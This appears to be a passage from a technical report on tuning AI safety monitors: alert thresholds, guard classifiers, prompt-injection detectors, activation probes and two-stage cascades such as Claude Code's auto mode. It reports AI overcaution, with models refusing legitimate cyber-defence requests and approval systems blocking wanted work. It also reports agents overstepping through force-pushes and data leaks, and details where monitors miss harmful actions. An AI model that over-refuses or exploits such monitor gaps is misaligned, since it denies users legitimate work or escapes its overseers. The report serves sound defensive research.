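This is the cost rule with the time spent checking counted separately. If *S* is the cost a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of checking and *F* the further damage from a false alarm, a comment is worth posting when its probability of being correct is above (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*). Suppose checking costs $20 and a false alarm does a further $10 of damage. For a bug that would cost $100, a comment is worth posting if it is more than 27% likely to be correct. For a typo that would cost $5, the threshold is 200%, so even a comment that is certain to be correct is not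 worth posting.

The argument for precision depends on how developers behave. Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because people find them impractical and bypass them. As an invented example, if a reviewer catches 90% of bugs but developers read only a fifth of its comments, they notice 18% of the bugs. If a second reviewer catches 60% and developers read four fifths of its comments, they notice 48%. Lower recall helps in practice only if developers read enough additional comments to make up for the bugs the reviewer misses.

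OpenAI adjusts the balance between recall and precision through the reviewer's instructions. In a talk, Trębacz said that telling GPT-5 to list every possible issue gave high recall and poor precision, while telling it to report only serious bugs gave high precision and poor recall. OpenAI also had people evaluate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, recording how many were incorrect and how many were high-impact. GPT-5, with a default prompt and only the changed lines to read, found many high-impact problems but raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for code review, was less likely to make incorrect or unimportant comments. This comparison doesn't show what a stricter threshold would achieve by itself, because the improvement came from training, and OpenAI reports further gains from access to the whole repository.

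Developers often act on the deployed reviewer's comments, 52.7% of which led to a change in the code. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. But OpenAI gives no comparable figures for a version tuned for recall, so these rates don't show whether putting precision first was the better choice. Trust in the reviewer also makes the problems it misses more dangerous. Trębacz reports that some people have started to rely on the reviewer for verification, and warns that they may take its approval to mean that code is safe to deploy.

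### When a miss costs far more

The same formula favours recall when a miss could be catastrophic. Missing a style problem costs almost nothing, while missing a command that erases a customer database could cost millions. If a miss costs $5 million and a false alarm $5, the threshold drops to one in a million. Few monitors can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, so a monitor using this formula might flag almost everything. Developers would then do better to forbid the activity or reduce the cost of each false alarm.

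OpenAI already uses different priorities depending on who has to deal with false alarms. During training, automated checks grade the code that a model writes. Trębacz and colleagues want those checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are over-sensitive, because no developer has to stop work to read the results. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended.

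False alarms still matter during training, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check may start to write overly cautious code, which would frustrate its users. OpenAI therefore trains its user-facing reviewer as a separate task. For a monitor of agent actions, the same reasoning suggests a low threshold when an alert only triggers another automated check, and a higher one when it interrupts a person, unless the possible harm is severe enough to justify the interruption.

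### Why a threshold cannot rescue a weak monitor

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* found that calibrating a single threshold is simple and effective, but that the monitor is only as good as the signal it uses. Two studies from 2026 show how much the quality of that signal matters.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that take less than a millisecond per step and never call a language model. The main monitor learns from successful runs to predict each step of an agent's work, including its text, its tool use and the model's uncertainty about its words. It adds up the prediction errors over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Dubey set the threshold so that 95% of a separate set of successful runs stayed below it.

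At this 5% budget, the monitor caught 71% of failures, with an actual false positive rate of 4.4%. However, Dubey simulated those failures with a program that generated the records of each step without running an agent. The full paper bases no claims about deployment on them, but the abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* gives the 71% next to a count of 2,823 agent runs and doesn't mention the simulation.

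The monitor did worse on real agents. In one comparison, it caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 successful runs (17%). On a collection of runs from another research group, its AUROC was a respectable 0.745, but at the 5% budget it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random flagging would catch. Most of those failures ended within three steps of the first mistake, leaving little time for errors to accumulate. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one language model and used it on another, it flagged 75% of successful runs.

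A check that recalculated the agent's final total from the data its tools had returned did better than the monitor on the 63 successful runs. It raised no false alarms on them, and it caught 60% of failures. With a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 5%, and the check only works on tasks that have a total to recalculate. But Dubey could not have obtained a signal this good by moving the monitor's threshold.

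Kudum and colleagues studied code review in a setting where a miss is serious and the signal is weak. For each of 360 programming issues, they collected one patch that passed its tests and one that failed, and they used 200 of the issues for the final test. In addition to the four AI reviewers, Gemini 3.5 Flash acted as a monitor and scored each patch's risk of failure. Ordinary code then applied the cost rule. Rejecting a patch corresponds to raising an alert, so accepting a bad patch is a miss.

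When a miss counted as much as a false alarm, the combined system accepted 58% to 68% of patches, depending on the reviewer, and did better than rejecting everything. When a miss counted ten times as much, the threshold fell to 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%, and every variant rejected every patch, whether it used a reviewer, the monitor or both.

The reason is the monitor's error rates. When Kudum and colleagues reduced its score to a warning or an all-clear, the monitor had a sensitivity (recall) of 0.545 and a specificity of 0.650, so its false positive rate was 35%. Those rates give the following counts for the 200 failing and 200 passing patches in the final test.

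| | Failing patches | Passing patches | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 109 | 70 | 61% |
| All-clear | 91 | 130 | 41% |

If a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $10, a patch is worth accepting only if its chance of failing is below 9.1%. Patches that the monitor clears have a 41% chance of failing. Accepting them all would cost $910 for the bad ones, plus $70 for the good patches that received a warning, while rejecting all 400 patches would cost $200. For an all-clear to be worth acting on, the monitor would need a recall of at least 93.5% at the same false positive rate. Changing the cut-off didn't help, since the variants that used the monitor's full score also rejected every patch.

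The result depends partly on the test's failure rate, which was 50% by design. If only 10% of patches failed, a patch's risk of failure would be about 7% after an all-clear and about 15% after a warning, so the monitor could help decide which patches to accept. With the same 10:1 weighting of errors, its verdict would change the decision only if between about 6% and 12.5% of patches failed. At lower failure rates the weighting would favour accepting every patch, and at higher rates rejecting every patch, whatever the monitor reported.

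## Training and informing the monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms

A monitor that better distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones can raise fewer false alarms without missing more harm. Developers can improve a monitor by changing the examples it learns from, the information it reads and the way it turns that information into a score.

### Reacting to vocabulary

Many false alarms occur because a model treats certain words or topics as evidence of harm. This is especially likely in computer security, because people who defend a system discuss the same tools and weaknesses as people who attack it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 2,390 requests from a cyber-defence competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Three chat models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, including those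 they deflected or answered too vaguely to be useful.

The study, by researchers at the data company Scale AI, measures refusals by the chat models themselves, not alerts from separate monitors. But every request came from a legitimate defender, so the refusal rate is in effect a false positive rate. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none of those about reading logs.

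*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that models refused 30.5% of requests containing any of eleven attack-like words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass", which is 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Campbell calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data and attributes the higher refusal rate to the models' reliance on surface cues.

The study's figures support a weaker conclusion. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the eleven words, and that those requests account for roughly 36 of the 291 refusals. When Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals from the attack-like words and any claims of authorisation, the AUROC was 0.572, barely better than guessing. When they used a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning, it was 0.827. The models therefore seem to refuse requests that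 resemble harmful ones as a whole, and a developer who corrected only their reaction to the eleven words would leave most of the refusals in place.

Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. The model refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, against 11.6% of the others. Rewriting those requests to remove such claims lowered the rate to 13.7%. One possible reason is that attackers often make the same claims falsely. The model refused 50% of requests with both an attack-like word and a claim of authorisation, but there were only about ten of them. Campbell recommends that the surrounding system signal authorisation to the model, since anyone can type a claim into a prompt.

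All these rates are probably too high, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. On a sample of 200 responses, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human judges counted 35%.

Separate monitors have the same weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers of chatbot exchanges on harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them and the largest Qwen3Guard model in the test flagged 20%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, but was worse than both at telling harmful from harmless text on the other test sets.

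### Training on harmless lookalikes

The usual remedy is to add harmless examples that resemble harmful ones to the training data, so that the words they share stop predicting the label. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) applied this to detectors of prompt injection, text that tries to make an AI model follow an outsider's instructions. Li and Liu built a test of 339 harmless sentences containing words common in such attacks, such as "ignore". Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99% of them.

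Li and Liu reduced this bias in their own detector in four steps:

1. They trained the detector on a large collection of attacks and harmless text.
2. They fed it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to treat as a sign of attack.
3. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of those words.
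4. They added the sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

The false positive rate fell from 36% to 13% on the 339 test sentences and from 19% to 14% on other harmless text, while recall rose slightly, from 76% to 77%. A standard technique for discouraging such shortcuts also reduced the rate on the test sentences to 13%, but it cut recall to 66%. Most of the improvement on the test sentences depended on retraining from scratch. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing detector on the new sentences, it still flagged 32% of the test sentences.

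At an earlier stage of the same work, Li and Liu added only attacks to the training data. They generated 435 extra samples to cover formats, such as emails and spreadsheets, that were rare in their collection of attacks. Recall rose from 70% to 76%, but the false positive rate on the test sentences rose from 25% to 36%. A developer who adds new attacks to the training data should therefore also add harmless items of the same kind.

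The improvement from 36% to 13% probably overstates the benefit for real traffic, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test sentences by much the same procedure. The 14% rate on other harmless text is also far too high where harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million agent actions, it would produce about 140,000 false alarms.

Google DeepMind uses harmless lookalikes to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) calls them "hard negatives". Security experts selected and labelled the short examples, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The longer examples are synthetic conversations that discuss security without becoming malicious.

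Lookalikes remained difficult even after this training. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 6.7% of new short lookalikes and 11.5% of lookalike conversations, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given written instructions but no such training, flagged 14% of the short lookalikes and 20% of the conversations. This comparison doesn't show how much the training helped, because the two monitors differ in much more than their training data and the study didn't include a probe trained without lookalikes.

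Lek and colleagues changed the training task instead. Most guard models learn to produce a single verdict, safe or unsafe, and can often get it right by spotting a few telltale words. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well each verdict explains the whole text:

Score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

To estimate the two probabilities, the program hides some of the words and has the model predict them, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. If the words are easier to predict when the text is assumed to be unsafe, the score is positive and the monitor raises an alert. Any word can affect the score, so "mosquito" can lower a score that "kill" raises.

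LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of the harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording, about half WildGuard's rate. On the other test sets, the two had almost equal average scores on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, at 84.9 and 84.8 out of 100. However, Lek and colleagues used the default threshold of 0.5 for every model. Some of the difference in false alarms may arise because the same threshold gives each model a different balance between false alarms and missed harmful content.

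### Choosing what the monitor reads

Training can't help if the monitor lacks the information that shows an item is harmless. For example, a reply that names two cleaning products and the poisonous gas they form is safety advice if a parent asked which products to keep apart, but the monitor can't tell this if it reads only the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced two filters, one for prompts and one for replies, with a single filter that reads each reply together with its prompt. The share of live traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. Paid testers found serious ways around the new filter about half as often per attempt, although they found only two in total. The change required 50% more computing, partly because a larger model now read the replies. The larger model may account for some of the improvement, and the two systems also protected different chatbots.

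The prompt can also mislead a monitor. For example, a monitor may flag a chatbot's harmless refusal because the question was harmful. When Lek and colleagues tested this, the prompt changed the verdict on a reply in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guard models, and in 6% for LLaDA-Guard. Models with separate instructions for judging prompts and replies largely avoided the problem.

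When a code reviewer sees only the changed lines, the information it is missing is often in another file. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. They describe only the combined effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

More reasoning also helped OpenAI's reviewer. With a small reasoning budget, it found a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed. A larger budget mainly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, so limiting reasoning may be riskier for AI-written code.

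Anthropic shows auto mode's classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands, leaving out the agent's prose and the results that its tools return. Adding the prose and tool results lowered the classifier's performance on the 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence on the verdict. Tool results can also contain instructions planted by an outsider.

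Leaving out the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. When the messages were included, the classifier identified the danger in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. Anthropic gives no error rates for the alternatives it tried, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

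Because of the restricted view, when an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Users can supply some other missing facts in the settings. By default, auto mode trusts only the repository in use, so the classifier may treat a company's own storage as an outside destination for confidential data. If users list the company's storage and internal services, the classifier is more likely to allow such transfers.

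### Training a probe to ignore brief spikes

A probe costs very little to run, because the model it protects has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues trained one to score an exchange after every token, which is a word or part of a word. At token *t*, it combines the activations from all the model's layers, written *a*ₜ, into a score:

zₜ = W · aₜ + b

Training sets the weights W and the constant b. For a score z, the probability of harm is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score of 0 means 50% and a positive score means harm is more likely than not. A single high score anywhere in a harmless reply could stop it.

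During training, the probe therefore uses the average of the last 16 scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

Suppose the monitor raises an alert when the score is above 0, and a harmless reply scores −4 at every token except one, where an unusual chemical name scores +6. On its own, that token would have a 99.8% probability of harm and raise an alert. The average over the 16-token window is (15 × −4 + 6) ÷ 16, or about −3.4, which is a probability of about 3%, so the monitor raises no alert.

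Now suppose a reply turns harmful and every token from then on scores +2. After ten such tokens, the average is (10 × 2 + 6 × −4) ÷ 16 = −0.25. After eleven it is +0.125, and the monitor raises an alert. Averaging has delayed the alert by ten tokens, and the monitor would miss a harmful passage of ten tokens or fewer at that score. Cunningham and colleagues found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best, and that the monitor missed more with smaller or larger ones.

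In live use, they replace the window with a running average, which needs only one stored number:

new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old average

How well this suppresses spikes depends on α. If α is 1/8, the +6 spike raises the average from −4 to −2.75, which triggers no alert. If α is 1/2, the average rises to +1, and the harmless reply triggers an alert.

The second change is to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Each training exchange has only one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. If every token counted equally, the conflicting labels would push the probe towards a 50% score on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by its score:

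Loss = Σ wₜ × ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ ÷ τ)

Here *y* is the exchange's label, and ℓ, the ordinary penalty at one position, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. The weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the position where the probe came closest to a false alarm. In a simplified example with 100 positions, 99 have an average score of −4 and one has +3. With equal weights, the loss would be about 0.05, and training would barely correct the mistake. With the weights above, the one bad position gets 92% of the weight and the loss is about 2.8. In a harmful exchange, most of the weight falls on the most suspicious passage, so a low score on a harmless opening adds almost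 nothing to the loss.

Cunningham and colleagues tested averaging and the weighted loss on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to extract dangerous information. They set each version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that rate, each change reduced misses, and the two together worked best. A developer could raise the threshold to trade some of this improvement for fewer false alarms, but the study doesn't measure how many fewer.

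The probe missed only slightly more attacks than a text classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues do not state how many more. A refusal rate of 0.1% on general conversation can hide a much higher rate among chemistry students, because they make up so little of the traffic.

### Combining monitors with different errors

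A second monitor can correct the first one's mistakes only if it makes different ones. Suppose two monitors each flag 1% of harmless items, and the system raises an alert only if both flag the same item. The false positive rate falls to 0.01% if their errors are independent, but stays at 1% if they are wrong about the same items. Requiring agreement can also lower recall, since two monitors with 90% recall and independent misses would both catch only 81% of harmful items.

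Cunningham and colleagues average the scores instead:

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If a chemistry question scores +2 on the probe and −4 on the text classifier, the weighted average is −0.7 and the monitor raises no alert. If an attack scores +6 on the probe and −1 on the classifier, the average is 2.85 and the monitor raises an alert, though the classifier alone would have missed the attack. Averaging can therefore catch some attacks that would be missed if both the probe and the classifier had to flag them. In the production system, the classifier reads only exchanges that the probe has flagged.

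The probe reads activations, while the classifier is a separate model that reads text, so they plausibly make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe and the small text classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the small classifier also reduced misses much more than combining the two text classifiers did, at the same refusal rate on WildChat.

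The evidence is weaker for false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues compared the rankings only on attacks, so their comparison doesn't show that the text classifier corrects the probe's mistakes on harmless science questions. They also chose the weights using the test data, which tends to make the result look better than it is, although equal weights did almost as well.

### Probes on very long inputs

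Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a method of combining token scores can work on short inputs but fail on long ones. They tested probes on prompts that included whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They had trained most of the probes only on short inputs. The table gives false positive rates for short coding requests and very long harmless prompts, and miss rates for harmful requests placed within very long prompts.

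| Monitor | False positives, short | False positives, long | Misses, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole input | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest running average, α = 1/2 | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest individual token scores | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

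Averaging over the whole input hides a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest token scores finds the request, but among a million harmless tokens, some may also spike and raise a false alarm. The ten-token window reduces both problems, as Anthropic's 16-token window is meant to. The probe also learns how much weight to give each token in the average.

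Training directly on long inputs gave slightly better results than the ten-token window but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. When harm emerged over several turns of a conversation, the ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks and the probe trained on long inputs missed 29%.

These rates also depend on how Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds. They counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on lookalikes. A company whose customers are mostly security engineers would need different weights, because the lookalikes would be its ordinary traffic.

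## Sending alerts to a second, more careful check

A developer can also recheck a monitor's alerts before acting on them. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute reads everything, and a second pass that uses more compute reads only what the first check flags. Kramár and colleagues trace the design to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images. Its first layer used little compute and quickly rejected most negative examples, so only the ambiguous ones needed heavier processing.

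### How a cascade works

A cascade handles each item in up to three steps:

1. The cheap check reads the item. If it finds nothing wrong, the item goes through and nothing else examines it.
2. If the cheap check flags the item, the system sends it to the second pass, which may use a larger model, more reasoning or more evidence.
3. The system blocks the item or raises an alert only if the second pass also flags it.

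In a single-stage monitor, a flag interrupts a developer or blocks a customer's request. In a cascade, a flag from the first check only triggers a second check, which uses some computing and adds a short delay, so the first check can flag far more items. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost $5 and a miss cost $5,000, which put the threshold at a 0.1% chance of harm. If an unnecessary second check costs one cent, the same rule puts the first check's threshold at about 0.0002%. In practice, the limit is how many items the developer can afford to check twice.

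The second check can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a harmful item that the first check missed. If the first check catches 90% of harmful items, the two together can't catch more than 90%, however good the second check is.

This limit makes some first checks of little use. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a two-stage check for overlays, such as pop-ups, on 2,364 web pages. To keep 95% of the overlays, the first check had to forward 89% of the pages, which saved very little computing. When it forwarded 36%, it lost 40% of the overlays. The paper recommends running the larger model on every page unless computing power is very limited.

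A developer who is more worried about misses can instead send the items that the first check cleared to the second, and raise an alert if either check flags them. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this screening and the usual arrangement confirmation. Screening recovers some misses but adds the second check's false alarms to the first's. It is also expensive when harm is rare, because most traffic then needs both checks. The paper warns against combining the detections from screening with the costs of confirmation, as an earlier version of its own cascade had done, because no single system achieves both.

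As with any two monitors that have to agree, the cascade's rates are simple products if the errors are independent:

Cascade recall = recall of the cheap check × recall of the second pass

Cascade false positive rate = false positive rate of the cheap check × false positive rate of the second pass

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer systems by attacking them, gives an example with a base rate of 5%. The cheap first check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the second check has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 10%. Together, they have a recall of 76.5% and a false positive rate of 3%. Adding the second check raises precision from 14% to 57%, and a reviewer receives about 67 alerts per 1,000 items instead of 330.

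In practice, the two checks are rarely independent. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs and amount to "one detector with extra latency". It recommends a second check that uses another company's model, another kind of evidence or a fixed rule. Multiplying the two checks' rates still works when they are dependent, if the developer measures the second check's rates only on items that the first check flagged.

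### Auto mode's two checks

Claude Code's auto mode is a good test of that warning because both of its checks use the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its results in March 2026. Both read the user's messages, the agent's commands and the same rules. The rules list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion and sending internal data outside the company. They also list exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares.

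The quick check and the careful check receive the same input except for the final instruction. The quick check has to answer yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, and err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the careful check compares the action with the block rules, then with the exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. This shared input lets the careful check reuse most of the quick check's computation.

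Anthropic tested the checks on 10,000 real commands from employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False positives, real commands | Misses, real overreach | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The contribution of the careful check follows from the difference between the rows:

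- **False alarms:** the number fell from about 850 to 40, so the careful check cleared 810 ÷ 850, or 95%.
- **Real overreach:** recall fell from 93.4% to 83%. Since 83 ÷ 93.4 is 0.89, the careful check discarded about 11% of the correct alerts.
- **Synthetic leaks:** the number caught fell from 982 to 943, so the careful check discarded 39 ÷ 982, or about 4%.

Two prompts to one model can therefore work as a cascade, at least when only one allows reasoning. However, Anthropic doesn't report how the careful check would have done alone on all 10,000 commands. Its false positive rate might have been nearly as low, in which case the quick check's main benefit would be to save computing.

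The effect on precision depends on how often agents overstep, and Anthropic gives no figure for that. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, and recall is the same as on the 52 real cases, a million commands would produce the following alerts.

| | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
| Both checks | 830 | 3,996 | 17.2% |

At a base rate of one in 10,000, precision would rise from 0.1% to 2%.

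In the table, the careful check removes about 80,900 false alarms and loses 104 correct alerts, or roughly 780 false alarms for each correct alert. It is therefore worth using if a miss costs less than about 780 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $5 and a miss costs $5,000, the ratio is 1,000, so the check would save about $405,000 on false alarms but add $520,000 in missed harm. If one command in 10,000 were harmful, the check would lose only a tenth as many correct alerts and save about $350,000 overall.

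This calculation makes the quick check look better than it is, because it assumes that people would keep using a monitor that blocks one harmless command in twelve. Many would probably turn it off, and it would then catch nothing for them.

The 11% figure is also very uncertain because it represents only about five discarded alerts. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The 6.6% miss rate is probably an average over several runs, since in a single run on 52 cases it would mean 3.4 misses. The 0.4% false positive rate was measured on 10,000 commands, but Anthropic doesn't state whether these include file reads and edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. If they do, the rate among the commands the classifier checked is higher than 0.4%.

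### Remarks mistaken for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then runs a force-push, a command that overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats a user's approval of one action as permission for similar actions later.

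Many false alarms concern risky commands that the user did ask for, and the careful check can clear them only by finding evidence of that request. It may discard correct alerts because it accepts weak evidence, and so also clears commands that nobody authorised. A stricter standard would catch more unauthorised commands but also block more that users wanted. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm.

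The synthetic leaks fit this explanation, though Anthropic doesn't apply it to them. The careful check discarded only 4% of the alerts on those leaks. Few users say anything that resembles permission to send passwords to a stranger's server, so the check would have had less reason to clear these alerts.

By August 2026, Anthropic's auto mode had "hard denies", actions the classifier is meant never to approve, even at the user's request. They cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and companies can add others. A user who wants to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command himself. This avoids misses caused by wrongly concluding that the user consented, but it adds false alarms when the user did consent. That is reasonable where a mistake can't be undone and legitimate requests are rare.

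Anthropic also gave the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo Research then retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic didn't publish a new false positive rate with these results, so it isn't clear whether the changes also caused more false alarms.

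The cascade can fail almost completely when the main question is whether an action was permitted. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, it blocked about 30% of the unsafe actions it read and 32% of the safe ones.

### Giving the second pass new evidence

Careful reasoning doesn't help when the text being checked leaves out the deciding fact. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that cleans and rebuilds a project. The same command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the file it calls is different.

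Their system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It writes a short report of the files that the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task. If it approves, the changes stay. If it doesn't, the system restores the snapshot.

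Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version counted as a false alarm. They used the same approving model throughout and varied what it could read.

| What the approving model reads | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
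|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the model the whole conversation made it stricter without helping it tell dangerous tools from safe ones. Predicting the effects reduced harm but left false alarms unchanged. Only the observed effects reduced both harm and false alarms. When a weaker approving model was given the observed effects, its false alarm rate also fell, from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of its dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

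Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model. It blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without an approval system.

These tasks suit Caper unusually well because the harm is clear from a command's effects but can't be seen in the command itself. The false alarm rate of 1.0% represents one false alarm among 102 twins, and each system ran each task once. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, another group's benchmark of coding requests that can go wrong, where 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode. The agent completed 48.6% of the tasks safely with Caper, 44.0% with auto mode and 57.4% with no approval system, so both systems also prevented some legitimate work.

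Caper runs every command, so it isn't a cascade. A developer could use less compute by doing a trial run only when a first check, which reads the text, flags a command. That should remove many false alarms, but it would miss the command that deletes source code while appearing to tidy up, because its text looks harmless and the first check wouldn't flag it. A trial run also can't undo an email or a change to a remote database, so the developer has to block or simulate such effects.

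### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's newer chatbot filters use a cascade mainly to save compute. Cunningham and colleagues first built one from two language models. The smaller model checked every exchange, and a model that needed about three times as much compute per exchange checked the 10% or so that the smaller one flagged. The smaller model still accounted for about 77% of the total compute. If the larger model uses 1 unit per exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33, and the second pass adds only 0.1 on average. Reducing the compute for the second pass would have saved little, so they replaced the smaller model with a probe that needs far less compute.

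The system ran silently on live traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second pass, where the system combined the probe's and classifier's scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. It would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. In a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second pass cleared about 99% of what the probe flagged.

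Because the system combines the scores, the classifier can't simply overrule the probe the way auto mode's careful check can overrule its quick check. Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a combined score above 0. If the probe scores +4, the classifier has to score below about −4.9 to clear the exchange. Combining the scores protects correct alerts in which the probe is confident, but it makes the probe's confident false alarms harder to remove.

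The final comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++* covers four systems and gives their computing use relative to the oldest. The last column counts serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
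| Single filter reading both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Most of the fall in refusals came from the change to a single filter. Adding a cascade lowered the rate only from 0.038% to 0.036%, and the version with a probe raised it to 0.050%. The clear benefit of the cascades was lower cost, although some of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software. For the cascade of two language models, cost fell by a factor of 5.4, and updating the larger model alone accounted for a factor of 3.

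Even the small differences in refusals may not be due to the filters. The systems protected different chatbots at different times, and Cunningham and colleagues measured the final one in silent mode. Testers also found too few vulnerabilities to rank the last three systems. If the cascade with a probe were as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, the expected number of serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would be about two, and testers found one.

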